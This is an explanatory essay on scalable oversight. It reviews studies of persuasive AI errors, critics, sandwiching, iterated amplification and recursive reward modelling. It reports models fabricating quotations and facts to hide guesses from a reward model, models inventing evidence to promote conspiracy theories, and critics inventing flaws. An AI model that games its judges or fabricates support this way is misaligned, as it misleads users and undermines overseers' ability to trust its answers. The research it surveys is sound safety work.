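This is one case, diagnosed by the company that caused it, and we can't infer from it how often the model's advice was wrong. It does show that a leading developer can miss the problem and release an affected model to the public. It also involved users as judges, whereas most experiments use hired raters. A hired rater usually has no stake in whether a stranger's business idea is good, but the user who had the idea would like to hear that it is. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues is strong evidence about training on hired raters' feedback.

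Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, collected evidence from 3,996 Americans on whether people give better ratings to an AI that supports a false belief. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with an AI system that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. A fact-checking model classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

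In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale). They also found the AI that argued for it more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more. Judges with these preferences would give the false answer the higher reward. The researchers suspect the AI arguing for the theory had an easier task, because people had chosen theories they already found partly credible.

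The preference was not stable, though. When Costello and colleagues combined all four of their experiments and kept only the conversations in which the AI argued as instructed, the AI that argued against the theory got somewhat better ratings. Agreement may therefore help an adviser win approval with some models and some audiences, but not reliably.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In most persuasion experiments, researchers instruct a model to change people's minds and measure how well it succeeds, without training it on approval. These experiments are still relevant because they show what a judge responds to and whether a model becomes less accurate when it gives the judge more of that.

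The largest comparison is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and gave their opinions before and after. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and used an AI system to check the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims. The system's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

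Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- The most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It was 27 percent more effective than simply telling a model to be as persuasive as it could. With this instruction, 62 percent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.
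- That version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model after the initial stage, but the details are not public.
- In the test closest to approval training, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. An open model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points of persuasion and cost 2.2 points of accuracy.

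The loss in the last case was small. Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations were an exception to the pattern, becoming 4.9 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims. Each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and models that made a great many claims got more of them wrong. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since one model told to use fabricated information became less accurate but no more persuasive. In terms of the earlier model of quality and appeal, a long list of claims has appeal whether or not the claims are right.

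Newer models may partly avoid this trade-off. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a persuasive chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7 percent of its claims passed the accuracy test. The study examined only one model at one time. Accurate claims can also support a false conclusion, so the result does not show whether the chatbot's advice was right.

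Costello and colleagues found that AI arguments for true conclusions were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for false ones. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version had similar effects (11.9 and 12.9 points). Very large changes of mind were more common after arguments against the theories. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points after hearing the case against a theory, compared with 7 percent after hearing the case for one.

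The researchers then instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and the resulting increase in belief fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. The model remained about as good at arguing against the theories. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which it failed to argue for the conspiracy at all, often because it started listing real facts and ended up arguing against it.

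This is an impressive result for one extra instruction, but even with it, the model convinced some people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. The method also depends on the model's ability to distinguish true claims from false ones, which is a reasonable assumption for the moon landing but less so for the chemistry of a particular town's pipes.

Developers' choices also made a large difference. The fourth experiment used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. When told to argue for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did so and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. Between 41 and 89 percent of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite the same instruction, and belief fell by 14 points.

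Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found little evidence across 18,978 conversations that people can sense when a conversation partner is making things up. People's sense that their partner had lied or invented things barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

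In the same experiments, AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to short messages written at human speed. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. An assistant that produces four pages of reasons in a minute has the same advantage in volume over a human consultant, and the manager has little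 chance of noticing which reasons are false.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

These experiments may exaggerate the effect of AI persuasion in everyday life. Participants were paid, and typically spent 14 minutes discussing a political issue with a stranger. In a blog post quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, a commentator named Stafford argues that people are naturally sceptical and can choose whether to expose themselves to persuasion. The 2025 paper describes long, dense political conversations as hard to sustain outside a survey, and the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, also calls the real-world impact uncertain.

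The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI systems had also raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later there was no detectable effect on people's willingness to donate.

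People may also be more careful when their reputation is at stake. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say whether they would share it. Talking to an AI that argued against the theory made people much less willing to post in its favour, while talking to one that argued for it made them little more willing, even though private beliefs had moved about as far in both cases. A second AI conversation that rebutted the false claims was enough to make people believe the theory less than they had at the start, but this correction required somebody to know which claims were false.

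These replies are stronger for political campaigns than for advice. Someone who asks for advice has chosen to listen, and is likely to read the answer because they need it. The effect fades, but that is less reassuring here because the manager must choose a plan this year and cannot easily reverse it if the argument seems weaker ten months later. For training, only the immediate effect matters, because raters give their verdicts within minutes of reading.

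One result suggests that experience helps. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, although people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction. An experienced manager who trusts the assistant could fall into both groups.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A persuasive error can be a confident guess with no long argument behind it. If a judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and never approves "I don't know", an assistant whose guesses are always wrong still gets more approval by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

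The disputed reading task required the model to choose one of two answers, even when the shortened story did not contain enough information to tell which was right. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model learned to guess and then to hide that it was guessing by inventing quotations and facts. The reward model could not penalize this because it had not seen the story.

Even if the model had been allowed to decline to answer, training would have taught it to do so only if the reward model scored an admission of ignorance higher than a well-argued guess.

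## Giving the judge explanations and critiques

Judges approve persuasive errors partly because they lack knowledge or time, and a model has plenty of both. A developer could let judges question the assistant about its answer, or have a second model point out the answer's flaws. But a model that helps judges can also be wrong and convincing, so its help may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

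### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such help. Researchers call it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts on the chosen task. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written, and experts score the results only at the end. In a version for water utilities, managers would answer corrosion questions with an assistant's help, and chemists would mark the answers. The aim is to find a method reliable enough to use without experts, because a model may one day know more than they do.

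Bowman and colleagues ran the first test, using exam questions and timed reading questions. To simplify the design, they chose questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts, and they let participants chat with the model but not retrain it. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant that often made mistakes.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
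| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best automatic method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People who could talk to an unreliable model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without it. They described cross-examining the model. On exam questions, they asked for separate facts and definitions before asking the question itself. They also asked whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation in between to see whether the model's answers changed. On the reading task, they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them.

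The experiment was easier than real supervision in one important way, because the researchers revealed the correct answer after each question. Participants could therefore learn when to trust the model, which the utility manager can't do. The researchers also left out the best unaided scorer in each group, because those two people already outperformed the model. Participants who had the model's help were overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question had the maximum confidence allowed, 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time.

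### Answering when you know, deferring when you don't

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the conversations and came to a less hopeful view. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. We might expect the opposite if questioning the model was what helped. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

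This strategy could explain all of the participants' improvement. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43 exam questions out of 100 and guesses among the four options on the other 57. They will score about 57, as the participants did unaided. If they instead accept the model's answers on those 57 questions, and the model is right 57 percent of the time, they will score about 76, close to the 75 that participants scored with the model's help.

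The match doesn't prove that people behaved this way. Difficult questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern could appear even if questioning the model helped. But the match does mean that the result could have occurred without anyone spotting an error in the model's reasoning.

The strategy stops working as models improve. If a better model gets 95 questions right, including all 43 that the person knows, the person will catch none of its five errors, and the two together will score 95, the same as the model alone.

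The reading task is better evidence that people can supervise a model. Few participants could have known the answers already, because nobody had time to read the story. Recchia and colleagues also found no link in this task between the length of a conversation and its success. But the participants had the text and could check a quotation against it in seconds.

### Confidence that grows with research

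Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two options, and few participants knew enough to answer unaided. The model's answer was right three times out of four, so anyone who always accepted it would score 75 percent.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the details of the first experiment, in which 192 participants each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their instructions included the questioning strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues. Half of the participants first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each option.

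The participants who saw no arguments got 69 percent right, significantly worse than the 75 percent they would have got by accepting the model's answers. Those who saw both arguments got 73 percent, which is not clearly different from 75. Across all the questions, the arguments brought no significant benefit, but when the model was wrong, people who had read them were more accurate than people who had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Reading a case for each option made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer, which plausibly explains the result. That caution is a disadvantage when the model is usually right, and the same people's probability estimates were somewhat less accurate overall.

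In 72 conversations, a participant still reached the right answer although the model had been wrong when asked directly. In 40 of these, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by asking in different ways, or did both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose errors are consistent with one another.

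The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving their final estimates. They all knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of the word for "cry".

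The list did not help. Participants who had it got 73 percent right, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Even with the paid research, both groups did about as well as they would have by believing everything the AI told them.

People also became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

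Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would have found one had the answer been wrong. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of the suggested research points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The utility manager could spend an afternoon online and find many pages confirming that phosphate coats the inside of pipes. Those pages wouldn't show whether the coating will hold in this town's water, but the manager would probably feel surer of Plan A after reading them.

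The research had some value, since confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The researchers also note that they tested only simple methods and lay judges. Still, their result is consistent with a review they cite of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

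How a model presents its help seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked the facts in AI answers with help from an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

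### How a critic works

An explanation supports the answer, so a trusting judge has little reason to look for its weak points. A critic, meaning a model that points out flaws in another model's answer, directs the judge's attention to them:

1. One model answers the question.
2. The critic receives the question and the answer and writes a list of flaws. It may attach each one to the passage it concerns.
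3. The judge checks each claimed flaw and discards those that are mistaken.
4. The judge rates the answer in the light of the flaws that remain. A developer can then use the rating in training.

Suppose a critic tells the utility manager that the phosphate dose on page three comes from a study of water much softer than the town's. The manager could not have found this flaw, but can confirm it by comparing two figures.

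A judge has to check all of an answer to confirm that it is right, but one confirmed flaw is enough to show that something is wrong. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, chose several artificial tasks because they show this advantage of critiques clearly. In one, a model puts a long list of words in alphabetical order, and the critic names two neighbouring words that are in the wrong order. The judge can compare those two words without reading the rest of the list.

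Assessing a whole answer gets harder as the answer gets longer, while assessing one step that a critic has singled out does not. If a judge assesses each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of assessing every step of a forty-step argument correctly is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. The chance of assessing the singled-out step correctly is still 95 percent, provided it is no harder than the others.

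A critique can be as hard to judge as the answer it criticizes. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Judging the answer may depend on complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. Other flaws have no single location, as when a program fails because of how several distant parts interact. A critic that finds no flaw has not shown that the answer is right, since it may have missed one.

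### What critics find, miss and invent

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested their critic on summaries that answered a question about a text. People looked for flaws in the summaries, either unaided or with eight critiques from a model. With the critiques, they found about 50 percent more flaws. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

To check whether people were just accepting whatever the critic told them, the researchers had some writers plant a flaw that was hard to detect and record what it was. People found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the critic's help and 27 percent without it. The writers considered 71 percent of the flaws reported with help to be valid, against 73 percent of those reported without help, so the additional flaws were mostly real. However, the task was not very difficult, and the researchers had trained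 the critic only to imitate human critiques and had never rewarded it for convincing anyone.

The same paper suggests that a model may detect flaws it does not state. The researchers had a model write two summaries, then chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each contained a flaw or a person's judgment of how serious the model's written criticisms were. Using the model's estimate led to better summaries than using its critiques, and larger models did not close the gap. On addition and a reading comprehension task, using the critiques worked better.

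Such a gap would be bad for the manager, because the assistant could contain information suggesting that Plan A will fail while a critic built from the same model lists only spelling mistakes. A less worrying possibility is that the model recognised the writing style of people whose summaries tended to be poor, without detecting any particular flaw.

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to real coding work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. Because they used RLHF, the critic learned from raters' approval and could have started writing convincing criticisms of sound code. To guard against this, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. When the contractors rated critiques of those programs, they knew of at least one real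 flaw that a good critique should mention. Raters agreed with one another less when they had no such reference, and critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. But a person had already caught these errors, so this result is weak evidence about errors that people never notice.

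The researchers came closer to those by running the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second look confirmed a serious one 24 percent of the time. When contractors re-rated such answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24 percent figure covers only answers it had flagged.

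CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer lists. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" does not establish which setting would produce the best ratings for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. The resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. But a contractor can run the code to test a reported bug. The manager has no such test for a claim about corrosion, and might reject a sound plan because of a flaw that doesn't exist.

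The study did not train a new assistant on the improved ratings, which would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant, but they acknowledge that a critic could add its own consistent biases, which are the kind that training exploits.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) extends this work from short programs to scientific papers. In the study, 45 scientists assessed the criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews. Pairs of AI reviewers shared 21 percent of their criticisms, compared with 3.1 percent for pairs of humans,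 so adding more AI critics would bring in fewer new points than adding more people.

A critic may not need to be as able as the model it criticises. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a model that solved 71.7 percent of the problems from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It scored 75 percent after revising its answers using critiques from a model that could solve only 40 percent. The gain was about two problems out of 60, and poor critiques reduced it. The experiment tested whether critiques could help the stronger model, which is easier than helping a judge who knows less than either model.

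A critique can mislead a judge even if everything in it is true. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests, based on a small feasibility study, that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors focus on. A manager who has confirmed nine small faults in the report on Plan A may not think to ask about a tenth that the critic left out.

### Testing critics against known errors

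Most experiments on helping judges record only whether the judge accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. This can make a critic look better than it is. If the answer is wrong and the critic invents a flaw in a sound part of it, a judge who believes the critic will correctly reject the answer. This counts as a success, although the critic would have been just as persuasive about a right answer. To tell real flaws from invented ones, researchers need to know where the error is.

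*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five collections of worked answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with expert notes on their errors. For the science questions, GPT-4 drafted a false solution to each problem. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, then rewrote most of the drafts so that the error would fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. They also marked the step where the first error occurred. Researchers can test a critic by checking whether it identifies that step.

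In the programming collection, GPT-4 often gave bad reasons for a correct verdict. It wrote 648 arguments for the correct verdict on whether a program worked, and experienced programmers found problems in 323 of them. The researchers had sometimes told GPT-4 which verdict to defend.

Labels like these take experts a long time to produce, and experts can't always supply them. For the medical collection, the researchers chose exam questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong and had two clinicians examine each of its answers. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on a question, with internet access. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable.

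## Breaking a question into parts that a person can check

Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones, and splits those again, until a person can check every part. This is more ambitious than using a critic, which directs the judge to a few flaws and leaves the rest of the answer unchecked.

The utility manager could begin by splitting the question about lead into three:

- Which streets have lead pipes, and how old are the pipes?
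- How acidic is the water, what else does it contain, and how much does this change over the year?
- How much phosphate would Plan A need, and can the treatment plant add that much every day?

These questions are still too big to check. The question about pipes becomes one question per street, and then smaller ones, such as what the installation record for a particular house says. A clerk can answer that by opening a file. The manager then uses the records to list the lead pipes, uses the list to estimate how many homes are at risk, and combines that estimate with the answers about chemistry and dosing to choose a plan. Someone has to check these steps too, because correct parts can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Further splitting doesn't help when a house has no record, or when the question is what the river will contain in eight years.

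### Iterated amplification

A full set of sub-questions for a real decision could run to many thousands, far too many for people to answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model to answer them, using a procedure they call iterated amplification:

1. A person receives a question and writes a sub-question that would help to answer it. A copy of the current model answers the sub-question. The person asks a few more in the same way and then combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
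2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, which is choosing sub-questions and combining replies. It then stands in for the person on most questions, since people are slow.
3. The main model trains on the resulting questions and answers until it can give such answers directly, without any sub-questions.
4. The person, now helped by copies of the improved model, can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

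*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a person answering questions with access to a model M. The procedure repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

At first the model's replies are random, so the person can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers, and the person can then use the model's replies to answer slightly harder questions. The only standard of correctness is the person's way of splitting questions and combining replies.

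The argument that the answers will be correct resembles a proof by induction. A question is level 0 if the person can answer it correctly alone, and level n + 1 if the person can answer it correctly given correct answers to sub-questions of level n or below. The model learns the level-0 answers from the person, so it gets those right. If it gets everything up to level n right, then the person and the model together get level n + 1 right, and the next model learns those answers. So the model eventually gets every level right. With three sub-questions to each question, a level-10 answer depends on 59,049 level-0 answers, but the person never has to combine more than three answers at once.

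This argument needs several assumptions:

- Every question that matters must have a level, meaning that people can split it all the way down to questions they can answer alone.
- The person must choose the right sub-questions and combine the replies correctly.
- The trained model must reproduce the answers faithfully, including on questions it has not seen. Its training must therefore cover all the sub-questions that people might ask along the way.
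- Small errors must not grow from one level to the next.

Christiano and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy, even if only by 10 percent. That is enough for each model to improve on the last, but the improvements can level off well before the answers are correct. Persuasive errors also threaten this assumption, because the person who combines the copies' replies has to judge them and may build a wrong but convincing reply into the answer that the next model learns.

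### Recursive reward modelling

Iterated amplification requires people to assemble an answer from its parts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the helper models for evaluation instead. In recursive reward modelling, the main model produces a complete answer, a person rates it with the helpers' assistance, and the ratings train a reward model as in ordinary RLHF. People train the helpers the same way, on narrower tasks whose results are easier to rate.

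One of their examples is a model that writes a fantasy novel. Helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, so the user doesn't have to read every draft. For the water utility, one helper could recalculate the phosphate dose and another could compare the town's water with the water in the cited studies. Nobody would have to build a plan from parts, so the main model could recommend one the manager would never have thought of.

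This approach relies on answers being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for yes-or-no questions. The same goes for a choice between Plan A and Plan B, where rating the answer is as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues expect evaluation to become easier again when the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The earlier experiment in which people grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers gives some reason to doubt this.

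The helpers must also cover every aspect of the answer. If nobody rates how a plan affects copper pipes, training may push that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a list of aspects to evaluate and another look for omissions.

### Tests on puzzles, people and books

Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. A question about 40 shuffles splits into two questions about 20. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers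 said their results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

Experiments with people come closer to that question. They test factored cognition, the idea that one can solve a complex problem by splitting it into parts that can each be solved without knowing about the rest. *solving math problems by relay* describes a late 2018 experiment in which people worked on programming problems in ten-minute turns, each taking over from the last. The groups solved some problems but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that sometimes took the whole turn to read. This participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the experimenters thought little could be concluded from the results, because the choice of problems, the teams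 or the software could each explain the difficulties.

The research organisation Ought (2020) ran a more controlled test using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported it with sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

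People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the full procedure, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, a false positive rate of 4 percent. However, the judges disagreed widely, and Ought chose the rule for pooling their ratings after seeing the data. Two other rules would have lowered overall accuracy from 69 percent to 59 and 55 percent.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied decomposition to a more realistic task by training GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. At each level, raters compared alternative summaries with the text the model had been given, so they did not have to read the book. Collecting ratings from people who had read the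 whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per rating.

Two people read each of 40 popular new books and scored the summaries out of seven. A little over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a six, matching some human summaries, but the model's average score was well below the human average. Many of its summaries read like lists of events.

Summaries of whole books scored much lower than the output of any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. Someone who saw only the ratings of the steps would have overestimated the model. Including the upper levels in training did not fix this, because a model trained on just the first part of each book's tree did about as well.

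### Recent tests with language models

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine parts, answered them all, and sent people the parts it was least confident about. It then combined the answers. The method raised accuracy by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, by 18 on very hard academic questions and by 25 on reading comprehension. It lowered accuracy by 42 points on graduate-level science questions and made no difference on three tests of detecting deception.

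The gain in reading comprehension is weak evidence about oversight, because the model referred only 0.5 percent of the parts of those questions to people. The comparison also covered just 122 questions from eight sources, so a few answers could account for some of the changes. The paper is inconsistent about whether people saw the model's own answers to the parts, so it is hard to tell whether they checked those answers or copied them.

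Another approach divides up the work of evaluating answers instead of dividing the question. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether a critique of a critique is easier to produce than the critique itself. One group of people answered exam questions. A second group compared two of those answers and gave their own verdict, a third compared two of the second group's verdicts, and a fourth compared two of the third's. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent in the first group to 83, 91 and 94 percent in the next three.

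Much of this gain came from using more people. Each top-level verdict drew on the work of seven people. A majority vote among seven people who answered the question directly was right 86 percent of the time. The critiques therefore added about 8 points in mathematics and 10 on an English test.

The results were less consistent when people judged a model's answers and its self-critiques. On questions that the models answered better than people did, people scored higher after reading the model's work than they did unaided, and usually higher than the model. But adding the third level of critique lowered their accuracy in three of four comparisons. When models did all the judging, extra levels of critique helped little.

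### How errors accumulate

Suppose the case for Plan A has 100 steps, each 99 percent reliable, and errors are independent. The chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For a 95 percent chance, each step would have to be about 99.95 percent reliable. These figures apply to arguments in which every step must be right. But if the list of lead pipes is wrong about one house, the manager will probably still choose the right plan.

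Getting more than one answer to each step can fix much of this. If three people answer each step independently and the majority decides, a step goes wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, and all 100 steps are right 97 percent of the time. Getting two answers to each step and having an expert settle the disagreements takes less work. The expert would review only about two steps in 100, and all the steps would be right about 99 percent of the time.

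Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow from level to level or whether training could dampen them, for instance by using groups of models. A simple calculation shows that either can happen. Suppose each answer depends on three sub-answers, and combining them introduces a new mistake 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that three models vote on each sub-answer and make errors independently. If e is each model's error rate at one level, the majority is wrong with a probability of about 3e², so the error rate at the next level is about 0.01 + 9e².

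| Levels of splitting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate with one reply per sub-question | 1% | 4% | 12% | 33% | 70% |
| Error rate with a majority of three replies | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

With voting, the error rate settles at 1.1 percent however many levels there are. But in this approximation, the error rate grows if it starts above 10 percent, so redundancy helps only when the parts are already fairly reliable.

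Redundancy also requires independent errors, but iterated amplification uses copies of a single model, so adding more copies does little to correct mistakes that the model makes consistently. If all the copies share half of the errors in the 100-step argument, voting raises the chance that every step is right to only about 60 percent. Wen, Lou and colleagues found something similar when a model reviewed pairs of answers to difficult questions. When both answers were wrong, one of their models reached the right answer only 1.1 percent of the time.

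Spot checks can expose shared errors if the checker has another way to find the truth, but they are a poor way to establish that a single argument is sound. If one of 100 steps is wrong, checking ten at random will find it only 10 percent of the time. With ten wrong steps, the chance of finding at least one is 67 percent. Spot checks are more useful for measuring how reliable a model is across many arguments. If 300 random steps are all right, the error rate is probably below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.05 percent, as a 100-step argument requires, would take about 6,000 checks. Even then, the checks work only if a person who looks at a faulty step recognises the fault, and research on debate has cast doubt on that.

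Strict checking can also reject sound arguments. If judges wrongly reject 5 percent of sound steps, a rule that every step must pass will reject a sound four-step argument 19 percent of the time and a sound 100-step argument more than 99 percent of the time. Ought's best rule rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so a manager who used it would often turn down good advice.

### Judgements that depend on the whole

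A person can check every part perfectly and still miss something that is visible only when the parts are read together. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model, given only the passage, summarised it as a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also point out that a novel may build up love or resentment through details that are each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The model would leave them all out, and the summary of the book would lack its main theme.

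Ought's judges had the same difficulty. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was scattered across the review, so no short quotation could show it.

In the deception tests by Xu and colleagues, a model given a conversation about gardening broke the question into parts that covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes this as the objective disappearing at the decomposition step. Splitting the question about lead could cause a similar problem. The right dose of phosphate may depend on how acidic the water is, so a chemist and a dosing engineer could each answer their own part correctly and still produce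 a plan that fails.

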